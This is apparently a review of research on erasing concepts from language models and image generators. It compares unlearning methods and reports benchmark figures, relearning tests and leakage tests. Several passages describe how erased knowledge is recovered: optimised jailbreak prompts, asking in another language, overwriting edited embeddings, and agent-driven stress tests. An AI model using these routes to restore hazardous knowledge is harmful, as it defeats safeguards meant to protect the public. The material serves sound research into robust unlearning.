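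Measuring the dog concept in later layers after removing it from an early one could help separate these explanations. If the reading is zero just after the edit and then rises, the model has rebuilt the concept. If it stays at zero and the model still answers "puppy", the answer comes from other directions or from a direct link between the clue and the answer. A direct link is plausible for "puppy", but much less plausible for an unusual question such as "How many adult teeth does the animal that guides blind people have?"

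## Erasing a concept from a language model's weights

Erasure methods change a model's weights, unlike edits made while the model runs. Many of them work well when judged by output alone, because the edited model stops giving correct answers about the topic. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) also examined the weights in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* and found that most methods had barely changed the places where the knowledge seemed to be stored.

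### Tying a vector in the weights to a concept

The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The vectors v are part of the model's weights and are the same for every text, while the strengths m depend on the text. When a vector is active, it makes some words more likely and others less likely.

To find which words a stored vector promotes, Hong and colleagues take its dot product with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest scores. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B, the list includes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand", so they call it a concept vector for Harry Potter. A concept vector for dogs might have "dog", "puppy" and "leash" near the top of its list.

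Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, the two models in the study, each have 352,256 stored vectors. The researchers discarded 30% of them using a simple score. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised topic, and the researchers checked the best candidates by hand. Finally, they added random noise to each candidate and kept it in the benchmark, ConceptVectors, only if the noise changed the model's answers about that vector's concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors, for concepts such as Netflix, the Olympic Games and heroin.

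One vector may hold only part of a model's knowledge of a concept, so Hong and colleagues treat a large change to that vector as necessary but not sufficient for erasure.

### The answers change but the vectors do not

The researchers applied several erasure methods and compared each concept vector before and after. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2. The first column of numbers is the overlap between the old and new lists of top tokens, where 1 means the lists are identical. The other two columns are BLEU scores, which use word overlap to measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

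| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU, usual layers | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, layers near the vector | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

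Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to articles about the concept while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original. The preference training rewards the model for continuing a passage about the concept with text about something else. Both methods changed the answers greatly but left almost every concept-related token in place. They also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so much of their effect was not specific to the target.

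Adding noise to the concept vector alters less than 0.001% of the weights. It reduced the similarity between the model's new and original answers about the concept by about half, and left its other answers almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the vector matters, but the result is biased in the vector's favour because the benchmark only includes vectors that had already passed a similar test. The remaining similarity suggests that other weights also hold knowledge of the concept.

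Some of the wrong answers also do not look like ignorance. When asked which school Harry Potter attends, the model with the damaged vector produced word fragments and stray letters, whereas a model that had never read the books would more likely guess. After gradient difference, the model named a fictional boarding school that is not in the books.

Hong and colleagues then tried to bring the knowledge back with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. To track how much the model used the concept vector, they measured the vector's average strength, m, in questions about ten concepts. Training had reduced m from 2.50 in the original model to 2.14 with gradient difference and 1.42 with preference training. An automatically optimised prompt raised the two reduced figures to 3.51 and 2.92, above the original model's level without a jailbreak.

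Asking the questions in German had the opposite effect, lowering the strength to 1.51 even in the original model. The researchers suggest that a model may rely on partly different vectors in other languages. Damaging the vector for "dog" might therefore leave intact much of what the model can say about "Hund".

### Training the model away from a topic: RMU and ELM

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, disrupts the activations that a topic produces. It needs one set of texts about the topic and another set of ordinary texts, and trains a few layers to reduce the sum

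‖h − c r‖² on texts about the topic + α ‖h − h₀‖² on other texts

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and r is a random direction chosen once. The number c sets how far along r the activation should go, and α sets how much weight to put on keeping activations on other texts unchanged.

If RMU were used to suppress dogs, a sentence about a beagle following a scent would produce an activation that the later layers can't use, while a sentence about tax law would produce the usual one. The weights in those later layers can stay unchanged. The usual version of RMU edits fixed layers, regardless of where the concept vector is, which explains the overlap of 0.999 in the table.

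Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) has a more definite aim. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, want the edited model to write as someone ignorant of the topic would. They get a description of that behaviour from the model itself, by running it with two different introductions. One attributes the text to an expert in the topic and the other to a novice. The target probability of each next token x is

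P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose the text is "A border collie is bred to", and only three continuations are possible:

| Next word | Original | As an expert | As a novice | Target (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| herd | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| run | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| sleep | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

For "herd", multiplying the original probability of 0.60 by 0.20/0.80 gives 0.15. The other two words each get 0.20 × 4 = 0.80. Dividing each value by the total of 1.75 gives the last column. The correct word becomes unlikely, but sensible alternatives remain.

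ELM then trains a LoRA, a small addition to the early layers, to reproduce these target probabilities on texts about the topic. A second loss preserves the original probabilities on other texts. Smaller models still tend to write gibberish about the erased topic, so a third loss trains them on fluent continuations that follow the target probabilities.

The second loss was essential for preserving the model's general knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues erased knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The score fell from 58.5% to 56.6% with all three losses, and to 23.6% without the second, which is no better than guessing among four options.

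ELM reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter from 66.4% to 38.3%, while RMU reduced it to 51.0%. The researchers add that RMU might have done better with more tuning, and they report some loss on topics close in meaning to the target. On the hazardous topics, simple classifiers trained on the edited model's activations scored close to chance in every layer for both methods.

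A retraining test suggests that erasure may not fully remove a concept, even though the last result looks like real removal. Another group erased concepts from Gemma 2 2B, then briefly retrained the model on related text. Accuracy returned to about 85% of its original level after erasure with ELM and 79% after erasure with RMU.

### Editing features in the weights: PISCES and CRISP

That group had developed a method of its own, PISCES. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the same stored vectors as ConceptVectors but allow for the possibility that one vector mixes several concepts. They split each vector into features with a sparse autoencoder, which usually splits activations. This is reasonable because the autoencoder learned from the outputs of feed-forward blocks, and those outputs are sums of the stored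 vectors. The method has four steps:

1. List the tokens that each autoencoder feature promotes or demotes most. Keep the features whose lists are mostly about the target, and check them by hand.
2. Measure how strongly each stored vector contains each of these features.
3. Select the vectors in which a feature reaches a set share of its highest strength anywhere in the layer.
4. In those vectors, replace the feature's strength with a negative number, rebuild the vector and put it back into the model.

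Suppose a stored vector consists of 3 units of a dog feature and 2 of a "small" feature, and the dog feature's highest strength in any vector is 4. The edited vector could have −4 units of dog and still 2 of "small". It would then make dog words less likely whenever it was active, without changing its effect on other small things. The researchers edit only some vectors, because the autoencoder reconstructs each one slightly inaccurately and the errors add up.

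PISCES was compared with the methods above and with MEMIT, which edits many separate facts in one batch. The table shows Gemma 2 2B's accuracy after erasure as a percentage of its original accuracy. The questions about the concept were not multiple-choice.

| Method | Target concept | Similar topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
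| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

All four methods removed most of the correct answers about the target, but they differed mainly in what else they removed. MEMIT did by far the most damage, similar to what long series of ROME edits did in the earlier tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that removing uranium this way would require a list of every relation involving uranium that the model knows. The list for dogs would be even longer.

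*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also uses autoencoder features, but it trains the model to stop activating them. It runs the model on texts about the target and on harmless texts from the same field. It picks out the features that are active on many more tokens in the target texts than in the harmless ones, then keeps those whose total strength is also much higher in the target texts. For dogs, the harmless texts could be about cats and wolves, so a feature for "furry animal" would be excluded.

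They then train a LoRA with three losses. One reduces the strength of the chosen features on the target texts. Another keeps the model's activations on the harmless texts close to their original values. The third does the same at the last layer for a small set of harmless sentences about the target, so the model can still write coherently when the topic comes up.

In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered the two scores to 34.5% and 67.8%, and ELM to 41.4% and 62.2%. ELM had done better on similar models in its developers' tests. The developers of the winning method ran each of these comparisons, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all three methods lower accuracy more on hazardous biology than on ordinary biology.

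PISCES rewrites stored vectors, whereas CRISP trains the model not to activate certain features on certain texts. The features remain available for other texts, which makes CRISP precise but also suggests that a little more training might turn them back on.

### EMBER and the embeddings of words

All of these methods work on a model's layers. Before the first layer, the model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding, which may contain a good deal of information about the word's meaning. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) propose that untouched embeddings are one reason erased knowledge comes back so easily, and they introduce a method, EMBER, that edits them.

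EMBER collects the tokens that appear in 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the target and 300 sentences from elsewhere in Wikipedia. It places their embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a direction shared by several tokens, called an embedding feature. The entry Yᵢₜ is the amount of feature i in token t. For each feature, the method keeps only the largest 1% of these amounts and sets the rest to zero, so a feature describes a small group of related words. The embedding of token t is then

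eₜ = Y₁ₜz₁ + Y₂ₜz₂ + … + εₜ

where εₜ is whatever the features fail to capture.

The next step is to choose the features that belong to the target. EMBER keeps a feature if its average amount in tokens found only in the target sentences is more than twice its average amount in tokens found only in the other sentences. A language model then describes the group of words without knowing the target, and judges in a separate step whether the description fits it. On average, fewer than three features per concept remain. With C as the set of chosen features, the edit is

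eₜ ← eₜ − δ × (sum of Yᵢₜzᵢ over the features i in C)

Suppose the embedding of "puppy" contains 3 units of a dog feature, 2 units of a "young" feature and a remainder. Setting δ = 1 removes the dog feature and leaves the rest unchanged. With δ = 2, the embedding has −3 units of the dog feature.

The researchers tried values of δ up to 200 and chose one for each concept. On Gemma 2 2B, the average effect on the target rose rapidly until δ was about 50. At that strength, "puppy" would have −147 units of dog, which is so far in the opposite direction that the edit is hard to describe as removing the concept.

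But the direction of the edit does matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER alone reduced accuracy on the target from 84.4% to 45.8%, whereas random noise in the same tokens reduced it only to 76.9%. The researchers scaled the noise to the size of EMBER's edit on each token but tuned its overall strength separately, so the final changes may not have been equally large.

EMBER can be combined with any method that edits the layers. Suslik and colleagues combined it with RMU, with CRISP and with their own method, SNMF. SNMF factorises the activations inside the feed-forward blocks in a similar way, then removes the target's directions from the weights that read from the running vector and those that write to it. Their full method combines EMBER and SNMF.

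### Results on 18 concepts

The researchers targeted 18 topics, including Harry Potter, the Second World War, golf, uranium, cannabis and guns. For each one, they asked 50 questions about the topic and 50 about similar topics, such as other fantasy novels for Harry Potter. They measured general knowledge with MMLU. All questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

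| Method | Llama: target | Llama: similar | Llama: general | Gemma: target | Gemma: similar | Gemma: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 89.2 | 54.2 |
| EMBER | 45.8 | 85.4 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 86.4 | 53.7 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 43.4 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 | 29.9 | 80.8 | 51.8 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 32.9 | 70.9 | 52.6 |
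| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 29.2 | 82.0 | 53.2 |
| SNMF | 43.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 | 48.4 |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 37.7 | 77.8 | 51.0 |

Several methods brought accuracy on the target close to guessing, and most lowered general knowledge scores by only a few points. Accuracy on similar topics fell more, by 7 to 19 points with the methods that edited the layers. Adding EMBER reduced this damage in all six cases, perhaps because the edit to the layers could then be weaker.

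The damage was greater when the model had to write its own answers. Llama correctly answered 79.3% of these open-ended questions about similar topics before any edit, 44.9% after RMU, and 56.4% after RMU with EMBER. A model that had been made to forget Harry Potter could therefore also have trouble with questions about Tolkien. Experiments on image generators show more clearly why erasing one concept damages similar ones.

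### Relearning

An erased model that has really lost its knowledge should need to learn it again from scratch. To test this, Suslik and colleagues trained each edited model for two passes over paragraphs about the target. The paragraphs did not contain the answers to the test questions, so any correct answers that returned had probably been in the model already. The results for Llama were:

| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
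|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU had looked completely successful because the model's accuracy fell slightly below guessing. After relearning, however, the model regained about three quarters of its original advantage over guessing. It regained about six sevenths with CRISP and about one sixth with the full method. Accuracy measured just after erasure is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge remains.

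With the full method, accuracy also recovered by only 6 points on Gemma. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five of the concepts with five random seeds, the full method again had the lowest accuracy after relearning on Llama, at 40.8%, but RMU with EMBER was close at 44.8%. Most of the improvement over the earlier methods therefore seems to come from editing the embeddings.

The test could overstate what remains, because related paragraphs might help even a model never trained on the topic to rule out some wrong options. It could also understate what remains, because two passes are not much training. The researchers show that recovery had levelled off by then for RMU and CRISP on Gemma, but not whether longer training would undo the full method.

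The resistance to retraining may also occur because the embedding of "Hermione" has changed so drastically that the model can't process the name. When Gemma was asked who Hermione was after the full method had erased Harry Potter, its output was a request for more context that described "Who is" as a very general question, as if the name were missing. Brief training at a low learning rate may not restore such an embedding, so the model could fail the test even if later layers still contained some of the knowledge.

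The questions in these tests usually name their subject, so they can't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or just no longer recognises the word. One way to check would be to describe the subject without naming it. A model that doesn't recognise the word "dog" might still correctly answer many questions about the animal that barks and guides blind people.

Two limits that the researchers acknowledge also suggest that EMBER blocks only one route to the concept. It edits only English words, so a question in another language could get around it. Gemma normally uses the same vectors to read and write tokens, but EMBER changes only the copy used for reading, so an attacker could undo the edit by copying the untouched vectors over the edited ones.

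The edit at least tends to leave ordinary uses of a word intact. It changed at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama and 86 in Gemma. After the full method, Gemma still correctly described Prince Harry but could not name the main character of *Harry Potter*. The edit did more damage to words used almost entirely for the target concept. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck in a loop when asked to suggest a romantic film.

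### Producing an answer and recognising it

A model may be unable to give an answer and still pick it out of a list. The clearest example is PISCES, which Suslik and colleagues tested on eight of their concepts in Llama, once with settings chosen for open questions and once with settings chosen for multiple-choice questions.

| | Open questions | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 74.5% | 86.2% |
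| PISCES, tuned on open questions | 11.0% | 76.0% |
| PISCES, tuned on four options | 5.3% | 51.5% |

In the second row, the model can hardly answer open questions about the topic, yet it still chooses the right option on three out of four multiple-choice questions. Likewise, when the researchers tuned CRISP on open questions, the model still answered 61.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly. RMU worked almost equally well whether they tuned it on open or multiple-choice questions.

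Part of the explanation is that the right answer is compared with different alternatives in open and multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is what sound a beagle makes, and erasure has weakened the association without removing it, lowering the score of "bark" from 10 to 4. In an open question, any word or phrase can be the answer, so a vague phrase with a score of 6 beats "bark". If the only other options are "moo", "chirp" and "hiss", with scores of 1, 0 and 2, "bark" still wins.

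The effect of the training can also depend on the form of the question. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) erased knowledge about 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King, and tested for it with different forms of question. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama 3 8B, relative to its original value.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Four options | Spell out the answer |
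|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Concept redirection (ROCR) | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

Training to refuse uses questions and answers, and its effect shrinks as the test looks less like a question. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of ordinary text about the person, including words such as "1947", so it works about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank tests. But the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", which the training never made less likely, and spelling an answer character by character also uses different tokens. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly suppress particular words.

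The figures for four options need some adjustment, because guessing would still give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. Complete ignorance should therefore reduce that probability by at most about 65%, not 100%. Refusal training has a tiny effect even by that standard, while the gap for the other two methods is smaller than it looks.

ROCR, the researchers' own method, tries to avoid the problem by changing how the model interprets the name. It edits one matrix, much as ROME does, so that "Stephen King" leads to the internal representation of somebody else, such as Donald Trump. If v is the block's original output for King, h_King is the activation for King at that layer, and h_Trump is the corresponding activation for Trump, the new output is

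v′ = v + (h_Trump − h_King)

The edit takes about 21 seconds and leaves outputs for a large sample of other text unchanged. The model then describes King, in fluent sentences, as a businessman and politician. The edit works better than the other methods in all four forms, but it probably removes very little of the model's information about King. A question about the author of a particular novel might still retrieve that information without using his name.

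Testing whether a model's concept of dogs has been erased would require both open and multiple-choice questions. Open questions alone would make a method that only blocks the word "dog" seem much more effective than it is. Multiple-choice questions are stricter, but they test whether the model recognises the right words, and a model could recognise that dogs bark without being able to use that fact in an inference.

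### How far the results carry over to dogs

Almost all of these experiments target topics with fairly distinctive vocabulary. Words such as "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort" rarely appear outside Harry Potter, so an editor can find the weights or embeddings that go with them and change them with little damage to the rest of the model. Of EMBER's 18 targets, guns are probably the closest to an everyday category like dogs, but the main results are averages that do not show whether guns were harder to erase than golf.

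The ConceptVectors benchmark is even further removed from everyday kinds such as dogs. Its instructions to GPT-4 asked for specialised topics and ruled out commonsense knowledge, which would count against a vector for dogs. The researchers also left out the early layers, where they found more general concepts. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a model has a concept vector for dogs, or whether damaging one would have much effect.

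EMBER's method of choosing words would also cause problems. It edits a token only if the token appears in the sentences about the target and in none of the 300 other sentences. "Hogwarts" will nearly always meet this condition, but "tail", "ears" and "owner" often won't, and one chance mention in the other sentences would exempt "dog" itself. If "dog" did qualify, the edit would also affect phrases such as "hot dog" and "sheepdog trials".

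ELM relies on a model's ability to write like a novice. That ability is easy to imagine for virology, where most people are novices. But hardly anyone writes as though they had never heard of dogs, so the model has few examples to imitate, and its imitation might still include basic facts, such as that dogs bark.

PISCES and CRISP depend on an autoencoder with suitable features. Feature absorption could leave common breeds with their own features, which a researcher would also have to find and edit. ROCR would have a similar problem, since redirecting "dog" to "teapot" doesn't affect "poodle" unless the model connects the two through the edited matrix.

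The general findings seem more likely to apply to dogs than the exact figures. Stopping a model from talking about dogs should be easier than removing what it knows about them, and knowledge that looks erased when the model is tested with open questions should often reappear with multiple-choice ones. If anything, dogs should be harder to erase than Harry Potter, because knowledge of them is closely linked to knowledge of other animals and appears in far more kinds of text.

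Relearning would also be harder to prevent for dogs than for Harry Potter. A model has to be trained on text about Harry Potter to relearn it, but dogs appear in novels, news reports and carpet-cleaning instructions, so almost any further training on ordinary text could unintentionally bring back some of the knowledge.

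## Erasing dogs from an image generator and the cost to related categories

Methods that erased Harry Potter from language models also lowered accuracy on other fantasy novels. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some such damage is unavoidable when a model's representation of the target overlaps with its representation of something else. They first estimated this overlap in image generators, then erased dogs and other targets.

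### How an image generator uses a prompt

Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. The generator starts from random noise in a compressed form of the image, and at each of 50 steps a network predicts the noise and removes some of it. The network's cross-attention layers let each part of the image draw on the vectors for the words, so "dog" can influence the patch where a dog is forming. A decoder expands the result into a full picture.

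Erasing horses from this model shows two ways erasure can fail. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the model so that a prompt naming a horse steers the image away from horses. The retrained model still drew donkeys, but it also drew a horse when the prompt mentioned only a jockey. STEREO, a more aggressive method, first searches for artificial word vectors that bring the horse back, then trains the model to stop responding to those too. After STEREO, the jockey prompt no longer produced a horse, but the model could no longer draw a proper donkey.

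### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues define a region for each concept, made up of the activations that occur when the original model draws it. They widen each region by a radius ρ and calculate what share of the target's region also lies in the region of some other concept:

κ = (volume of the dog region shared with other concepts) / (volume of the dog region)

This entanglement coefficient is 0 if dogs share nothing with other concepts and 1 if they share everything. Nobody can compute such volumes directly for activations with hundreds of coordinates, so the researchers estimate κ from samples:

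1. Write 50 prompts about dogs, then swap in the names of ten related concepts and three unrelated ones.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the average cross-attention activation in a middle layer, halfway through the 50 steps.
3. Keep as neighbours the related concepts whose average activation is close to the average for dogs.
4. Set ρ to the median distance between two dog activations.
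5. Count the share of dog activations that have a neighbour's activation within ρ.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours found |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

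The estimate for dogs is fairly stable, between 0.76 and 0.95 in all the layers and steps tested, but the estimate for castles is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.20 at step 40. The researchers therefore rely on the order of the concepts, which changes much less.

All five of the neighbours of "dog" are themselves dogs. The fox, coyote, jackal, dingo and hyena were also among the related concepts, but none was close enough to count as a neighbour. The score of 0.89 therefore measures how much "dog" overlaps with its own members, and somebody who wants to erase the whole category would need to erase members such as labradors too. The castle's neighbours are mostly other kinds of building, which may explain part of the difference between the two scores. But snakes scored only 0.37 even though their neighbours were all snakes, such as cobras and pythons, so the type of neighbour can't explain the whole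 difference.

### A lower bound on the damage

The theoretical result concerns two quantities. An erasure is ε-robust if no prompt at all produces the target with a probability above ε. The damage γ is the average distance that the activations for other concepts move. Wang and colleagues derive

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

where L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activation moves by one unit. The argument has three steps:

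1. A prompt in the dog region originally produces a dog. After the erasure it does so with probability ε at most, so its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Prompts for other concepts whose activations lie in the dog region move by at least as much.
3. At least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts lie there, so the average movement is at least κ times that distance.

If L is 0.174, as the researchers estimate, and ε is 0.05, every dog activation has to move by about 5.5 units. Activations for other concepts would then move by an average of at least 4.9 units when the target is dogs and 1.5 when it is castles. The damage could be zero only if κ were zero or the erasure did nothing.

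To check that L is small, the researchers compared hundreds of pairs of prompts that differed by a synonym, a change of scene, a related concept or an unrelated one. No pair exceeded 0.174. They ran this check only on the original model, but the proof compares the original model with the edited one. They also assume that erasure moves every target activation by some minimum distance, although this already follows from the first step. Six methods for erasing horses moved horse activations by about 6 to 16 units on average. One of them, TRUST, moved activations for horses by 15.8 units, for related animals by 8.8, and for castles and cars by 3.1.

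The result depends much more on the other two steps. A donkey prompt and a horse prompt can have nearly the same activation at one layer but differ elsewhere in the network, so an edit might move one but not the other. Wang and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, reasoning that movement varies continuously across the region.

The third step has a more serious problem, because the proof needs the share of prompts for everything else that lie in the overlap, while κ is a share of the dog region. If the concepts are the 65 labels in the experiments, and only the five breeds and puppies in the table overlap with dogs, they account for 5 of the other 64 concepts, so at most 8% of the prompts can lie in the overlap, not 89%. The assumption is more plausible if the average covers only close neighbours. The researchers state the assumption, but their checks don't test it. The bound is a good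 reason to expect more damage where there is more overlap, but it doesn't establish how much damage there must be.

### Thirteen erasure methods

Wang and colleagues then erased the five concepts with 13 methods. A separate model, CLIP, labelled each picture with one of the 65 concepts. The table shows some of the results for dogs and castles. "Erased" is the percentage of pictures without the target when the prompt named it, and "leaked" is the percentage with the target when the prompt only hinted at it. "Neighbours" is the accuracy on neighbouring concepts as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

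| Method | Dog: erased | Dog: leaked | Dog: neighbours | Castle: erased | Castle: leaked | Castle: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.0 | 100 | 0 | 9.5 | 100 |
| SEOT | 68.0 | 30.0 | 84.20 | 98.0 | 6.5 | 98.21 |
| ESD | 75.0 | 17.5 | 93.51 | 88.0 | 6.5 | 83.03 |
| SAeUron | 78.0 | 18.5 | 4.27 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.0 | 20.0 | 63.05 | 100 | 1.0 | 83.10 |
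| STEREO | 100 | 1.0 | 1.81 | 100 | 0 | 31.96 |

SEOT adjusts the prompt's vectors during generation, and it did not reduce how often hints about dogs produced them. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the erased category back. It removed dogs from 96% of the pictures when the prompt named them, but hints still worked about three quarters as often as before. STEREO stopped almost all leakage, but it also removed related categories from nearly every picture that should have shown them.

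SAeUron switches off a sparse autoencoder feature, much like clamping a dog feature to zero. When used to erase horses, it preserved 82% of the related categories. It did badly with dogs, losing nearly all the related breeds while the model still drew a dog in 22% of the pictures generated from dog prompts.

No method averaged both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbours across the five targets. TRUST came closest, with 94.2 for erasure and 76.4 for neighbours. In the detailed results, castles and snakes, which have the lowest coefficients, were the only targets on which any method passed both marks.

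STEREO did more damage to related categories when the coefficient κ was higher. Its neighbour score was 31.96 when erasing castles, 27.60 for cats, 14.71 for horses, 13.75 for bears and 1.81 for dogs. The researchers later added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, and the rank correlation between κ and STEREO's neighbour score across all ten targets is about −0.81. The pattern is weak for gentler methods. ESD even preserved the dog's neighbours better than the castle's, though it also erased fewer dogs.

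The choice of method matters at least as much as the overlap between categories. STEREO and AdvUnlearn both removed castles from every image prompted to include one, but AdvUnlearn preserved 83% of the related categories and STEREO only 32%, so most of STEREO's damage to them was avoidable.

The researchers also measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. The distance rose from 75.9 for castles to 257.0 for dogs, almost in proportion to κ. However, they measured the distance at a later layer than κ. At that later layer, κ is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, and its rank correlation with the distance falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

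### Which losses count as damage

If the goal is to erase the whole category, STEREO's score of 1.81 for dogs is mostly a success, because the related concepts it lost were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. ESD's 93.51 is a failure by the same standard, because a user can still get an image of a dog by asking for a beagle.

A broader score gives some evidence of real collateral damage. It covers 650 pictures, including 250 of foxes, coyotes, jackals, dingoes and hyenas. The original model drew 78.9% of the 650 correctly, but after STEREO erased dogs, it drew only 4.8% correctly, or about 31 pictures. Even if all 31 showed those five animals, that would be only about one in eight of the 250. The exact figure is doubtful, though, because STEREO also kept 64% of the original accuracy on unrelated objects such as cacti. Those objects should have added more than 31 correct pictures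 unless the original model drew them poorly.

Cats are a cleaner test, since four of their five neighbours are wild species. STEREO kept 28% of the accuracy on the cat's neighbours. AdvUnlearn kept 72%, and its model drew no cats in response to names or hints. By these tests, a model can stop drawing domestic cats completely and still draw most lynxes and tigers.

### Leakage through a jockey

A prompt such as "a jockey at the racetrack" doesn't mention a horse, but most people would expect to see one in the picture. To write prompts like this, Wang and colleagues collected image captions that mention horses and picked out other words that often appear in them, such as "saddle", "stable" and "polo". They combined these words into 195 prompts that don't name the animal. The original model drew a horse for 75.5% of them. The rate was 33.5% after ESD and 7.5% after STEREO.

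The researchers attribute leakage to the way the model learned from captions. Photographs of jockeys usually contain horses, so "jockey" and "racetrack" produce activations close to those for "horse". If an edit acts mainly on the word "horse", these other words can still produce one. Similarly, a prompt for a shepherd with a flock on a hillside might bring back a sheepdog. If it does, the model can still draw a dog, and the edit only suppressed the category. A low leakage rate is weaker evidence that the category was removed, because other prompts might still produce a dog.

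Searching more widely finds more failures. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) used a team of AI agents to propose tests, criticise them, run them and learn from the results. Dogs were one of ten concepts the researchers erased from Stable Diffusion with ESD, and the agents got the model to draw a dog in more than half their attempts. Several simpler search methods succeeded even more often. The agents found failures in every erasure method they tested, though fewer after strong erasure.

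### Cups, wine glasses and animals

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested erasure on a hierarchy of 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as animals and vehicles. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts. After they erased "cup", the model drew a recognisable cup for at most about 10% of the prompts that asked for one. Its accuracy on wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 48%, depending on the erasure method and on which model judged the pictures. Across all the prompts, the damage was greater for objects closer in meaning to the erased one.

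Erasing a parent category affected its members much more in some groups than in others. Accuracy fell from 95% to 59–66% for kitchen objects and from 86% to 57–62% for indoor objects, but it changed little for most other groups, including animals. The animal group contained ten kinds, including dogs, cats and horses. Before the edit, CLIP recognised an animal in 93% of the pictures generated from prompts for these kinds. After Saha and colleagues erased "animal", the figure was between 90% and 95%, depending on the method. These figures are averages, but they make a large effect on dogs unlikely.

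These methods probably remove something narrower than the whole category, such as the model's response to the word "animal". If image models built "dog" from an animal part and a dog part, as the geometry of word categories suggests language models do, removing "animal" should also have weakened dogs. A narrower removal could also explain why ESD erased "dog" but not beagles.

If a model can still generate a member of the erased category, such as a breed of dog, Saha and colleagues count that as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as successful preservation. A researcher who erases dogs therefore has to decide whether the breeds should go too before choosing a score. If they should, erasing them one at a time may help. When Saha and colleagues erased every variant of a couch ("red couch", "large couch" and so on) in sequence, fewer couches came back than when they erased all the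 variants at once.

The researchers also found that erasure made the model more likely to give one object's attribute to another, a side effect that counting objects would miss. After they erased benches, for example, the model responded to a prompt describing a wooden bench and a bird by drawing a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the wrong object took on the attribute in 35% of pictures before erasure and 52–61% after.

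### SDXL and FLUX
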